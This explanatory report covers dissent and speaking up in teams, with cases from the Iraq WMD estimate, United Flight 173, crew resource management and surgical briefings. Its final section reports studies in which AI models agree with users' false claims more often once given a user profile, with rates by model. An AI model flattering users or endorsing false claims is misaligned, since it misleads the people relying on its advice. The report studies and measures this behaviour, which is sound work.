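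The claim that friendly teams are dangerous has held up poorly. The claims about leaders and procedures have more support: groups tend to consider fewer options under a directive leader, and they seem to do better when they work methodically. Aldag recalls in The Psychologist that he and Fuller had found at least four different views of what groupthink means, so saying that a team "suffered from groupthink" explains little unless it specifies what went wrong. For the invented surgical team, it is more useful to ask whether the surgeon presses for the plan or invites other views than whether the three members get along.

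### The Iraq weapons estimate

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged in a joint National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found no stockpiles of biological weapons, no substantial stockpiles of chemical weapons, and no sign that Iraq had tried to restart its nuclear weapons work after 1991. The WMD Commission, a presidential commission on the failure, called the agencies "dead wrong in almost all" of their prewar judgments about these weapons.

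The agencies wrote the estimate in a hurry. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), such estimates typically take three to six months. Work on this one began by September 12, the agencies' analysts held one all-day meeting on September 25, and senior officials approved it on October 1. Nobody sent the draft to outside experts. A senior official told the committee that outsiders would only have been "an amen chorus", because nobody held a different view.

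The Senate committee used Janis's term, groupthink, to describe how analysts, intelligence collectors, and their managers all presumed that Iraq had active weapons programs and read ambiguous evidence accordingly. Collectors had instructions to find out where Iraq's weapons were and how many it had, but not whether it had any. Analysts assumed that sources who denied the programs were lying or ignorant. When UN inspectors visited a suspected biological weapons site in late 2002 and found nothing, many analysts blamed the inspectors' inexperience.

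The WMD Commission's *Case Study* of Iraq describes in more detail how this happened. Iraq had used chemical weapons, had hidden its programs before, and had not accounted for its old stockpiles, so it was reasonable to suspect that it still had weapons. Over time this hypothesis "hardened into a presumption", and analysts began to require proof that Iraq did not have them. The clearest example is Iraq's attempt to buy high-strength aluminum tubes, which most agencies thought were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in conventional rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Analysts dismissed Iraq's statement that the tubes were for rockets as a cover story, so they counted evidence for either explanation as support for the centrifuge theory.

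Some pieces of evidence appeared to agree because the same source had been counted more than once. Nearly all the information about mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one man, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. The commission also criticized the president's daily intelligence briefings, in which repeated reports on one topic looked like mounting confirmation even when they all came from the same source. A team whose members share a source has the same problem on a much smaller scale.

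The Senate committee describes a related fault that it calls layering. The judgment that Iraq was making chemical weapons again, with up to 500 metric tons in stock, rested largely on a judgment that it might have been moving such weapons around in early 2002. That judgment rested largely on the presence of a particular type of tanker truck. Suppose each of three steps like these is 70% likely to be right if the one before it is. The final judgment then has a 34% chance of being right by this route (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), but an analyst who looks only at the last step would put the chance at 70%. A colleague can catch this mistake by asking what the judgment rests on, even without knowing anything about Iraq.

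The agencies had procedures for asking such questions, including devil's advocates and red teams, which are separate groups that challenge a plan or assessment. The Senate committee found that the agencies never used these to test the basic assumption that Iraq had active programs, because nobody saw the need. The closest they came to an outside check was an analysis of the aluminum tubes by CIA contractors. The contractors saw only CIA information, did not hear from agencies that might have disagreed, and finished in one day. The committee considered this an example of groupthink.

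Dissent did occur on narrower points. An agency that disagrees with part of an estimate can add a footnote, and the Air Force used one to object to the judgment that Iraq's small drones were probably meant to deliver biological weapons. It thought other missions were more likely. The judgment stood, but the committee later found that the footnote reflected the evidence better than the main text did. The Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, also criticized the process for appearing to treat some dissenting views as trivial.

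This was probably not groupthink in Janis's sense. He was writing about small, close groups, while the Iraq estimate involved many people in rival agencies, some of which kept information from each other. A shared history of being fooled by Iraq, a few bad sources and a rushed schedule explain most of the errors without assuming that analysts wanted harmony. More dissent might not have produced the right answer. The WMD Commission says that only a handful of Saddam Hussein's closest advisers knew of some of his decisions to give up the weapons. A good red team would more likely have led to an estimate that made clear how little anyone knew, which would still have been a great improvement.

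### Ways of building in dissent

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets common rules for US intelligence agencies' written analysis in Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203). ODNI's *Objectivity* page dates the standards to 2007 and their revision to January 2015. Analysts must describe how good their sources are, explain their uncertainty, separate information from assumptions, and consider alternatives. An amendment to ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) requires agencies to train analysts in these standards every year.

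The standards address many of the Senate committee's complaints, and they would have made the layering in the Iraq estimate harder to hide. But they apply to the finished document, and it is easier for a reviewer to check whether a paper mentions an alternative explanation than whether its author took it seriously. Other methods are designed to get someone to argue.

A devil's advocate is assigned to argue against the group's preferred view. After Egypt and Syria surprised Israel in October 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a small permanent unit to argue against prevailing assessments. The unit still existed when Hamas surprised Israel in October 2023, so having such a unit doesn't guarantee that an effective warning reaches the people who could act on it.

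A red team in intelligence work is a parallel group that starts from different assumptions and may reach a different conclusion. The best-known case dates from 1976. The agencies' latest estimate of Soviet strategic aims had not endorsed the worst case, and some outsiders demanded to see the same secret intelligence and draw their own conclusions. George H. W. Bush, then director of Central Intelligence, agreed. The outside group became known as Team B and the government's analysts as Team A. Team B reached a much more alarming view of Soviet intentions.

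*It's Time to Bench 'Team B'*, a Los Angeles Times opinion article, blames hard-liners who would not accept the balanced judgments of professionals. Mitchell, in *Team B Intelligence Coups*, sees the exercise as a forerunner of the failure over Iraq, and says unofficial offices sent misleading assessments directly to policymakers, bypassing agency analysis that didn't suit the White House. However, the official inquiries by the Senate committee and the WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had distorted the agencies' judgments. The accounts may be partly compatible, since an office can bypass analysts without pressing them to change their views. Either way, Team B shows that whoever chooses the dissenters strongly influences which way they dissent, so a red team that shares the leader's fears may only make the leader more certain.

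A premortem is much quicker, and the surgical team could do one in a few minutes. In this technique, popularized by the psychologist Gary Klein, team members imagine that their plan has already failed and each write down why. The anesthetist would probably write that the patient's heart gave out, and the nurse might then mention that the patient had fainted last week. Nobody would have to oppose the surgeon, because the surgeon would be making a list too. A premortem and the role of devil's advocate both require objections, but in a premortem members can raise doubts they really have. That is a good reason to expect it to work, though it isn't evidence that it does.

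### Does assigned dissent work?

Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues have tested whether people respond differently to a devil's advocate than to someone who sincerely disagrees. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes an experiment on this question. Participants considered how much compensation to award in a case and exchanged arguments with what they took to be other participants, whose arguments the researchers had actually written beforehand. Each participant favored low compensation and learned that two others agreed. Another person, B, either agreed or argued for high compensation. Some participants believed that B really held this view, while others believed that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. B's arguments were identical in both conditions, so any difference in how people responded had to come from what they believed about B.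 Afterwards, participants listed their thoughts, and the researchers counted them and noted which were the participants' own and which repeated what they had read.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, report that in an earlier comparison with authentic dissent, a devil's advocate mainly led people to think of more support for the view they already had. Their own experiment also measured the number and quality of solutions people came up with. Authentic dissent had better results than all three versions of the devil's advocate they tested: one whose real view people didn't know, one known to disagree with the assigned position, and one known to agree with it.

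The most informative version is the one in which the advocate believed the assigned position. That advocate still did worse than an authentic dissenter, which suggests that insincerity isn't the whole problem and that an objection loses some of its force simply because a role requires it. An interview in Behavioral Scientist, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, offers the explanation that one can't really argue with somebody who is pretending, but this fits an insincere advocate better than a sincere one.

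Another likely reason is that an objection is no evidence of a bad plan when someone was assigned to make it. In the hypothetical hospital, where 5% of surgical plans contained a serious error, 36 of the colleague's 131 objections were correct. A plan that the colleague objected to out of real concern therefore had a 27% chance of containing a serious error, up from 5%. If a devil's advocate objects to every plan, the chance stays at 5%. The surgeon can then learn only from the advocate's arguments, and only if willing to listen to them.

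Other research is more favorable to devil's advocates. De Dreu and Weingart cite a review by Schwenk, who found that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues also cite reviews in which assigned dissent improved group decisions. But they caution that the dissent itself may not be responsible, because these techniques also structure the discussion. A group might benefit just from having to go through the case against its plan, whoever presents it.

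These findings are compatible with Nemeth's, because Schwenk compared a devil's advocate with none, while Nemeth and colleagues compared one with an authentic dissenter. Together, they suggest that assigned dissent is better than no dissent but worse than authentic dissent. A team that has an authentic dissenter should therefore listen to that person before appointing a devil's advocate. De Dreu and Weingart also cite a 2002 study by Schulz-Hardt, Mayer and Frey, in which teams made better decisions when their members had disagreed before the discussion than when they had agreed. This result matches the later pilot experiment and adds to the case for choosing team members with different views.

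The form of assigned dissent matters too. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro had 25 groups work on a complicated planning task. Some used a devil's advocate, who criticizes the plan. Others used dialectical inquiry, in which the group also develops a rival plan from opposing assumptions and debates the two. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans. With so few groups, the comparison is rough, but it suggests that better assumptions take more time, which analysts can spare more easily than a surgical team with a two-minute briefing.

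Experience in real organizations is harder to interpret. The Iraq failure can't show whether red teams work, though it is sometimes cited as proof that intelligence agencies need them, because the agencies never used one on the central question. Team B did challenge a consensus, but its critics think it made matters worse. Israel's unit has operated for decades, but nobody can say how many mistakes it has prevented. None of these cases includes a comparable group of analysts who worked on the same question without a red team. Laboratory results on decision procedures are also mixed. One of the four such experiments that Esser reviewed found no benefit, and its groups took longer to decide.

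A formal role can make dissent easier to ignore. Janis describes how President Johnson's circle "domesticated" its doubters. Members could express doubts as long as they didn't do so in front of outsiders or question the group's basic assumptions. The aide whom Johnson called "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing" had a recognized place in the meetings, but the bombing continued. Officials who grow used to a dissenter may feel that they have considered the other side even when they haven't.

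The value of assigned dissent can therefore depend on how the team responds to it. In the earlier calculation, the team acted on every objection from a sometimes reluctant colleague and stopped 72% of errors. If a devil's advocate also noticed 90% of errors and voiced all of those, but the team acted on only half of the objections, it would stop 45%. The advocate would do better than the colleague only if the team acted on more than 80% of the advocate's correct objections. These numbers are invented, but they show how a role that removes the fear of speaking can still leave a team worse off than a colleague who sometimes keeps quiet but is believed.

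### Generative AI and intelligence analysis

Generative AI could both complicate and strengthen these safeguards. Language models are well suited to some routine parts of an analyst's work, such as searching large document collections and translating reports. They can also summarize evidence, suggest hypotheses and draft text, but these uses begin to influence the analyst's judgment. If an analyst asks a model for possible explanations of a shipment of aluminum tubes, the model's answer sets the options before the analyst has weighed any evidence.

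The fear is that this will push analysts toward mainstream interpretations. A model trained on vast amounts of text may tend to give the most common reading of an event in confident, orderly prose, and an analyst with a deadline may accept it. If many analysts use the same model, they may all start from the same reading. Junior analysts may also take fewer questions to their mentors, who would then have fewer chances to notice a bad assumption. This argument is based on how the models work and how busy people behave, not on measured changes in analysts' judgments. To measure such changes, agencies would need to compare assessments written with and without AI.

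On the other hand, a model can widen the range of hypotheses an analyst considers. It can produce ten explanations in a minute, and it has no career to protect. This might have helped analysts avoid some of the Iraq errors. The Senate committee found that analysts took Iraq's use of front companies as a sign that it was buying parts for weapons, although Iraq also used them to import legitimate goods. Analysts also failed to consider fully that Iraq might have given its former weapons scientists other work because it had no more weapons for them to build. If an analyst had asked a model for innocent explanations, it might well have produced both.

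The aluminum tubes are a harder case. Iraq had correctly told analysts that the tubes were for rockets, and they had rejected that explanation, so a longer list of hypotheses would not have helped them much. They needed someone who thought the rocket explanation was probably true and would keep asking why the tubes matched the rockets so exactly.

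## How do cockpits and operating rooms get junior members to speak up?

On December 28, 1978, United Airlines Flight 173 was approaching Portland, Oregon, with 189 people on board when its landing gear dropped with a thump and a jolt. The green light for the nose wheel came on, but those for the main wheels did not. The captain circled near the airport while the crew checked the gear and the flight attendants prepared the passengers for a rough landing. In the last half hour of the flight, the crew mentioned their fuel at least six times before the first engine failed, but they didn't turn toward the runway. About an hour after the gear dropped, the aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed in a suburb, killing ten people.

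The wheels had been down all along. A corroded part had let the wheels on one side drop too fast, which disabled a switch for the lights. The flight engineer had checked the mechanical indicators on the wings, which showed that the main wheels were locked. The flight manual allowed a landing on that basis.

In *Aircraft Accident Report United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas DC-8-61, Portland, Oregon* (1979), the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents in the United States, concluded that the captain failed to monitor the fuel and to respond properly to what his crew told him about it. AVweb's *Close-Up* reprints the report and gives the times of the crew's remarks. The aircraft began circling with about 13,300 pounds of fuel and burned about 220 pounds a minute, so it could stay up for about an hour.

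| Time | Fuel on board | What the crew said about it | Minutes to the crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17:49 | 5,000 lb | The first officer asks the captain what the fuel gauge shows | 26 |
| 17:50 | About 5,000 lb | The captain plans on 15 more minutes, and the flight engineer warns that this will "really run us low on fuel" | 25 |
| 17:57 | 4,000 lb | The first officer asks the flight engineer how much is left | 18 |
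| 18:02 | 3,000 lb | The flight engineer tells the captain, "We got about three on the fuel and that's it" | 13 |
| 18:07 | Nearly none in one engine's supply | The first officer says they are going to lose an engine, and the captain asks why | 8 |

The flight engineer's warning at 17:50 was correct. Fifteen more minutes of flying would use 3,300 pounds of fuel and leave about 1,700, enough for less than eight minutes. But the captain had asked for landing figures that assumed three or four thousand pounds of remaining fuel, and within about half a minute the engineer gave him figures based on three thousand. At 18:02, the captain answered the engineer's remark with "Okay" and went on to discuss what to do if the landing gear collapsed on touchdown. The aircraft was then about five nautical miles from the airport and flying away from it.

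Nobody had converted the pounds of fuel left into minutes of flight or said that they needed to land at once. The first officer said nothing that direct until 18:08, after one engine had stopped. The NTSB could not determine whether the two junior men failed to realize how serious the shortage was or realized it and failed to convey it. According to an inset that AVweb prints alongside the report, the first officer knew the fuel was low but did not express his concern convincingly. He certainly knew how many pounds were left, but the recording doesn't establish that he knew how few minutes they would last.

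The crew of Flight 173 may have failed at all three steps in the earlier veto calculation: noticing the error, voicing it and acting on the objection. The NTSB responded by recommending "participative management" training for captains and assertiveness training for everyone else in the cockpit.

### Errors that nobody challenged

Flight 173 was one of 37 accidents in the NTSB's *A Review of Flightcrew-Involved, Major Accidents of U.S. Air Carriers* (1994). The review covers the major investigations from 1978 to 1990 in which the NTSB held the crew at least partly responsible. Its researchers identified 302 errors. Seventy of these were failures to monitor or challenge another person's error, and they occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents. First officers made 54 of the 70. In 53 cases, the unchallenged error was one the NTSB had named as a cause of the accident.

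Some kinds of error went unchallenged much more often than others:

| Type of error | Errors | Unchallenged | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing track of the situation | 19 | 13 | 68% |
| Tactical decisions | 51 | 28 | 55% |
| Aircraft handling | 46 | 9 | 20% |
| Procedures | 73 | 11 | 15% |

A captain who forgets to switch on a piece of equipment is plainly wrong, and a first officer can point it out without questioning the captain's judgment. A bad decision is more open to argument, so challenging it can look like a challenge to the captain's authority. Timing is also a problem. Twenty of the 28 unchallenged decision errors were omissions, in which a crew member failed to act when the situation called for a change. A common example is a captain continuing an approach that should be abandoned. Nothing marks the moment to object to an omission, so a first officer may keep waiting in the hope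 that the captain will act. The surgeon's likely mistake in the invented surgical case, not ordering a scan, is also an omission.

We can't tell from these figures how often crews stay silent, because the review includes only accidents and leaves out every flight on which a first officer spoke up and prevented one. The NTSB also could not separate errors that colleagues missed from errors they saw but did not mention. In 11 of the 15 accidents with the relevant records, the captain and first officer were on their first day together. That suggests that unfamiliar crews are at greater risk, but the review gives no figure for how often crews on safe flights are new to each other.

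### Hints and commands

Fischer and Orasanu (1999), in *Cultural Diversity and Crew Communication*, studied how pilots phrase their objections. They gave 157 male pilots from three US airlines eight short descriptions of incidents in which the other pilot had made an error, and asked them to write exactly what they would say. In one, the pilot at the controls is flying toward thunderstorms that the weather radar shows 25 miles ahead. Captains read that a first officer was flying, and first officers read that a captain was.

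Captains mostly wrote commands, such as "Turn 30° right." First officers mostly wrote hints, such as "That return at 25 miles looks mean," which describes the radar echo and leaves the captain to work out what to do. Both groups became more direct when the danger was greater. Commands rose from 47% to 63% of captains' requests. First officers' use of what Fischer and Orasanu call crew obligation statements, such as "I think we need to deviate right about now," rose from 4% to 16%. But hints remained first officers' most common choice even in high-risk incidents. The remarks about fuel on Flight 173 were also mostly hints.

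Rank mattered more than gender. In a smaller comparison, female captains also preferred commands and female first officers preferred hints. Nationality made some difference. A specialist quoted in a Flight Safety Foundation article says that attitudes toward hierarchy affect how openly crews raise concerns, and earlier surveys had found European crews more hierarchical than American ones. Yet Fischer's *Cultural Variability in Crew Discourse* reports that when 376 pilots from three European countries did the same exercise, the gap between captains and first officers was smaller than in the United States. First officers in one European group even switched mainly to commands when the risk was high. Pilots' survey answers about hierarchy may therefore be a poor guide to how they would word a warning.

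Fischer and Orasanu then asked 63 other US pilots how well each kind of wording would get them to do what the speaker wanted. Captains and first officers both gave high ratings to crew obligation statements, which say what should happen but present it as the whole crew's problem, and rated them above commands even in high-risk incidents. Giving a reason raised the ratings further without making a request seem less direct. In the surgical case, this suggests a sentence like "We need to postpone until he's had a scan, because his heart may not take the strain." That is much clearer than the softened message the assistant proposed earlier, and still polite.

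Captains also thought first officers' hints were more effective than their commands, which seems to conflict with the accident record. The study's definition of effectiveness may explain this. Pilots rated whether a remark was appropriate to the problem "while maintaining a positive crew climate," so a remark could score well partly by being pleasant. The pilots also knew from the written description that something was wrong. A hint works well on a captain who is already looking for the problem, but the captain of Flight 173 was thinking about the landing gear.

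### What crew resource management teaches

Airlines now train crews in crew resource management (CRM), a set of methods for using everyone's knowledge while the captain remains in command. CRM developed from the NTSB's recommendation after Flight 173 and from work at NASA. United began the first comprehensive airline program in 1981. Programs differ, but four practices deal directly with speaking up.

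The first method is the briefing. Before a flight or a difficult part of it, the captain explains the plan and what might go wrong, divides up the work and asks the others to speak if they see a problem. On Flight 173, apparently nobody had the specific job of watching the fuel. A briefing at the start of the delay could have given that job to the flight engineer and set a limit, such as heading for the runway at 17:55 whether or not the cabin was ready. The engineer would then only have had to say when it was 17:55. Agreeing on a limit in advance makes it much easier to object when someone fails to act, because the team has already decided when to act.

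Crews also cross-check each other throughout the flight. One pilot flies while the other monitors, and one reads out checklist items while the other confirms them. Airlines set limits for the aircraft's speed, rate of descent and configuration at a fixed height on approach, such as 500 feet above the ground. If any of these is outside its limits, the crew should break off the approach and try again. The monitoring pilot can point to the limit instead of giving a personal opinion of the captain's flying.

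Graded assertiveness means starting with a mild remark and speaking more forcefully if that doesn't work. A common version has four steps: ask a question, state the danger, say what must change, and take action. The first officer of Flight 173 could have asked how much fuel was left, then said it would last 18 minutes, then said they needed to turn toward the runway now. Instead, he repeated the question several times and did not say what must change until an engine had failed. Many hospitals teach a shorter version in which the speaker says "I'm concerned," then "I'm uncomfortable," then "This is a safety issue." Everyone on the team learns the phrases, so a surgeon who hears the third one should recognize it as a request to stop.

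Under the two-challenge rule, someone who raises a safety concern and gets no adequate response must raise it again, and must take stronger action if the second attempt also fails. A copilot may take the controls, and a nurse may call a more senior doctor. Making escalation a duty helps people who would feel presumptuous deciding for themselves when to overrule a captain. But the rule depends on what counts as an adequate response. The captain of Flight 173 answered nearly every remark about fuel, so a crew that accepted any reply would never have reached the second challenge. For the rule to work, they would have had to treat a reply as inadequate unless he said what he was going to do.

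Contradicting a superior is awkward, so people need to practice it. The NTSB proposed in 1994 that the pilot at the controls in a simulator should sometimes make a deliberate error, so that the other pilot has something to challenge. It also cited research by NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which found that pilots' attitudes tend to slip back after an initial CRM course if no further training follows.

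### Does the training work?

Trainees generally like crew resource management (CRM) courses, but it is harder to show that the courses change how crews behave, and hardest to show that they prevent accidents. *Team training in the skies* (Salas, Burke and colleagues, 2001) reviewed 58 published accounts of CRM training in aviation and concluded that it generally improved learning and produced the desired behavior. *Does crew resource management training work* (2006) reviewed 28 more accounts, including some from medicine, shipping, nuclear power and offshore oil. Trainees still reacted well, but the results for learning and behavior were mixed, and the review could not establish whether the training had improved safety. *Crew resource management training effectiveness* (O'Connor, Campbell and colleagues) found only 16 evaluations that met the criteria for its meta-analysis. Participants in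 those evaluations rated the training about 4 out of 5.

Accident statistics don't establish whether crew resource management (CRM) training makes flying safer. US airline passenger deaths fell from 0.42 per million boardings in 1970–78 to 0.18 in 1986–88, according to figures cited by the NTSB. CRM spread during the second half of that period, but aircraft and air traffic control were changing too. Crews with access to the training still had accidents. GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, examined 169 accidents involving major airlines from 1983 to 1995 and judged that pilots' performance had contributed to about 30% of them. In at least a third of those, or about 15 accidents, the pilots had not applied CRM correctly. Better use of CRM might have prevented some of these accidents, but investigators may also find poor teamwork more easily when they know that a flight crashed.

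The best-known success credited to crew resource management (CRM) training is United Airlines Flight 232 in 1989. An engine failure over Iowa destroyed the aircraft's hydraulic systems, leaving it almost impossible to steer. The crew and an off-duty captain worked out together how to reach the airport at Sioux City, where almost 200 people survived the crash landing. The captain, Al Haynes, gave CRM part of the credit because he had not tried to solve the problem alone. No one can say how the crew would have done without the training, but the case illustrates that juniors who are used to speaking up can contribute ideas as well as catch errors.

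Hospitals have adapted CRM with even less evidence about outcomes. One program listed in *Interventions to improve team effectiveness within health care* used simulated emergencies to train staff in a pediatric cardiac intensive care unit. Afterwards, they considered themselves more likely to tell the leader of a resuscitation that the treatment was inappropriate, though they may act differently in a real emergency. The review graded this evidence C, where D is the lowest grade.

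### The surgeon's part

Assertiveness training puts much of the burden on the junior person, although the senior person has more control over whether speaking up is safe. Psychological safety is a team's shared belief that its members can ask questions, admit mistakes and raise concerns without being humiliated or punished. It doesn't require agreement, and it is different from friendliness or individual confidence. A nurse might feel confident after rehearsing a question with an AI assistant at home, but the surgeon's reaction would still determine whether anyone asked another question.

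Barzallo Salazar and colleagues (2014) ran a randomized trial of how a surgeon's behavior affects trainees' willingness to speak up. Later researchers cite it as evidence that even brief encouragement from a leader makes people speak up more. Because the surgeon's manner was assigned at random, the trial is stronger evidence about the effect of a leader's manner than a survey, in which outspoken people may just happen to work for approachable bosses. Encouragement may not have the same effect on someone who has worked under a harsh surgeon for years.

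*Feeling better informed and more confident to speak up* (Tschan, Timm-Holzer and colleagues, 2026) studied a set briefing that surgeons gave during real operations to encourage their teams to speak up. At a natural break in the operation, the surgeon pauses for 30 to 90 seconds and asks everyone to come to the table. The surgeon then explains how the operation is going, what comes next and what problems might arise, and invites questions and concerns. The study compared 165 operations before three Swiss hospitals introduced these briefings with 206 afterwards. At the end of each operation, team members rated on a seven-point scale how freely they could have asked questions or raised issues.

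| Role | Ease of speaking up, before | With briefings |
|---|---|---|
| Anesthesia staff | 5.75 | 6.09 |
| Nurses or technicians handing instruments | 5.91 | 6.28 |
| Staff working away from the table | 5.81 | 6.09 |
| Surgical residents | 6.07 | 6.06 |

The improvements are modest, partly because the scores were already high. Anesthesia staff's sense of being well informed rose more, from 4.83 to 5.55. This also matters for speaking up, since people can't object to a surgeon's plan if they don't know what it is. Residents, who are surgeons in training and stand beside the surgeon, reported no change on either measure. They may have had little to gain, or been reluctant to admit hesitating in front of the person who trains them.

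Tschan and colleagues asked people how easy it was to speak up but did not count actual objections. They compared responses before and after the briefings were introduced. Everyone knew about the briefings and a researcher was in the room, so some of the change may have come from the attention. Their earlier research linked the same briefings to better results for patients, including fewer deaths, but it was also a before-and-after study and can't show that speaking up was the reason. Anesthesia staff and those working away from the table found it harder to speak up during difficult operations, and the briefings did not help more in those operations than in easy ones.

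For the invented patient, a briefing like this would come too late to avoid the operation, but it might still prompt the nurse to mention that he had fainted. The anesthetist could then watch his heart more closely, or ask the surgeon to level the table and let out some of the gas.

A survey of trainees suggests that most now think juniors may question senior staff, but many still worry about doing so. *The role of communication in the operating theatre* (Belanger, Fitzgerald and O’Shaughnessy, 2026) surveyed 74 trainee anesthetists in Ireland. Ninety-one percent rejected the idea that junior staff should not question senior people's decisions. But only 60% agreed that they would speak up about a problem with a patient's care regardless of who might be affected, and 68% were at least somewhat worried about asking a senior colleague to correct something. Although 85% considered team briefings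 before a session important, 69% said their hospital did not usually hold them.

Belanger and colleagues handed out the questionnaire at the end of a compulsory communication workshop, which probably made approval of speaking up look stronger than it is on an ordinary day. Even so, the trainees still had worries. Telling them again that speaking up is important would probably achieve little, but holding the briefings they already want would at least give them a chance to speak up.

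### Where AI comes in

Some technology in cockpits and operating rooms gives everyone the same information. Airliners have long had automatic voices that warn both pilots at once of nearby terrain or another aircraft. Most follow fixed rules and don't use machine learning, but they sound regardless of who is in command, even when a first officer might hesitate to speak up. In 1994, the NTSB saw potential for flight-deck automation to improve monitoring and challenging. On Flight 173, a voice announcing "fifteen minutes of fuel" would have converted the pounds of fuel into minutes and given the first officer a warning to cite.

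Some newer operating-room systems use machine learning, for example to predict a drop in blood pressure from the patient's arterial pressure trace or to mark structures on the video of a keyhole operation. Everyone near the screen can see the result and dispute it, but a shared screen doesn't always keep everyone informed. Tschan and colleagues found that anesthesia staff felt less well informed during keyhole operations than during open ones, even though the rooms had monitors for the keyhole video. The staff may not always have had a good view of a monitor, or they may not have been able to tell from the picture alone what the surgeon intended.

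Other tools answer one person. By 2025, many doctors were using clinical chatbots, such as OpenEvidence, and documentation assistants that listen to a consultation and draft the notes. A colleague sees the chatbot's answer only if the doctor shares it, so the chatbot is private but not necessarily personalized. If it gives the surgeon and the anesthetist the same answer to the same question, it isn't personalized to either of them. A documentation assistant could affect a team without being personalized, for instance if it left the anesthetist's doubt out of a note that the nurse later relied on.

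*Reframing workplace safety, wellbeing, and performance among operating room nurses* suggests that AI may help with clinical decisions, documentation and monitoring workflow, but it also describes a risk that poorly integrated tools can add to nurses' mental load. These are general expectations and do not show that such tools are widely used.

Personalized assistants are not yet normally used during operations or flights. Surgeons' hands are occupied, and US airline crews may not use phones or laptops for personal purposes at the controls. Crews must also avoid all nonessential activity during taxi, take-off, landing and most other flight below 10,000 feet. Pilots do carry tablets with charts and performance calculators, but these don't adjust their answers to a pilot's opinions.

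Regulators have so far been cautious about AI in aircraft. The FAA's 2024 plan for assuring the safety of AI calls for introducing it step by step, and distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep learning in use. The European regulator distinguishes between AI that assists a person, AI that works with a person as a teammate, and more independent automation. In medicine, US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. A surgeon has time for this review the evening before an operation, but much less during it.

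Teams use briefings, cross-checks and the two-challenge rule once they are together, after members have done any preparation with a personalized assistant. A good briefing may still draw out a doubt someone has kept quiet, but the two-challenge rule applies only after someone makes a first challenge.

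## Does tuning an assistant to its user make it agree more?

Most experiments find that an assistant agrees more readily once it has information about its user, including when it shouldn't. The increase ranges from almost nothing to very large, depending on the model and on how researchers defined agreement. This could matter in surgery, where what an assistant tells a doctor the evening before an operation may affect whether anyone on the team makes the first challenge.

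### How personalization works

Custom instructions are the simplest form of personalization. A user writes something like "I'm a surgeon, so keep it short" once, and the software adds it to every conversation. Stored memories are facts the software picks out by itself. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, built such a memory by having a model extract details about a person from their past conversations, one chunk at a time.

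The software can include all of its notes about the user with each new question, as a profile, or look up only those that seem relevant. Wang, Wu and colleagues tested a lookup system in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026). It turns the question and each stored passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then gives the model the three passages that most closely match the question. A long conversation can work much like a profile even if the software stores nothing, because the model receives the earlier messages with every new question.

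A developer can also train the model further on one person's writing or choices. Jones and colleagues, whose work Jain and colleagues cite, did this with people's social media posts. The experiments below don't cover that method, so their results are about models that are given text about their users rather than trained on it.

Personalization can change an answer's style, its level of expertise or its viewpoint. The surgeon in the invented case might get short answers (style) that don't explain what an ultrasound scan of the heart measures (expertise) and that favor keyhole surgery (viewpoint). These three kinds of change are hard to separate in practice. An assistant might leave out a warning because any surgeon would know it, which would make the plan look safer even though the assistant had not taken the surgeon's side.

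### Why counting agreement isn't enough

Suppose a user makes 100 statements, of which 80 are right. One assistant agrees with those 80 and corrects the other 20. Another also agrees with 80 statements, but they include 16 of the 20 wrong ones, and it disputes 16 that are right.

Researchers need a way to tell when agreement is a mistake. Many ask a factual question, reply "Are you sure?" to a correct answer, and count how often the model abandons it. That doesn't work for personal advice, where there may be no correct answer. Some researchers instead use a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers judge who was at fault. If readers blamed the poster, the model's answer counts as sycophantic when it doesn't suggest the poster did anything wrong. This gives a clear standard, but it assumes the readers were right.

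After Bhattacharjee and colleagues label a user's claim, an AI grader sorts the reply into one of seven types, ranging from a strong challenge to explicit validation, with clarifying questions and omission in between. The label and the type together determine whether the reply agreed inappropriately. Drafting a document that relies on a false claim can count as inappropriate agreement, even if the reply never says the claim is true. So an assistant that helped the surgeon plan the operation without mentioning the heart could fail without flattering the surgeon.

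Three of the researchers checked the grader on 299 replies, and it matched their majority verdict on 275. In all 24 mismatches, the grader flagged a reply that at least two of them considered acceptable. The grader's rates of inappropriate agreement are therefore probably somewhat too high, though this should matter less when comparing the same model with and without a profile.

### What a matching profile does

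Bhattacharjee and colleagues used 3,298 test messages written by an AI model in the voices of 953 invented people. Each message is meant to tempt an assistant into endorsing a doubtful claim. In one, a high school student has built a college essay around the claim that schools with gender-inclusive housing have fewer mental health crises. The essay is due in three days, the student only vaguely remembers the source, and the evidence doesn't support the claim.

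Fourteen models answered the messages with and without a one-paragraph profile of the person just before the message. The profile raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in every model, by an average of 6.97 percentage points. The table shows the average and the results for five of the models.

| Model | Inappropriate agreement, no profile | With matching profile |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 0.2% | 0.5% |
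| GPT-5.2 | 5% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24% | 34% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 41% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 50% |
| Average of all 14 | 22% | 29% |

With profiles, the models give on average about one more bad answer per 14 responses, an increase of a third. But the models differ from each other by much more than that. If a hospital switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro without profiles to Claude 4.6 Opus with profiles, its rate of bad answers on these messages would fall from 48% to less than 1%.

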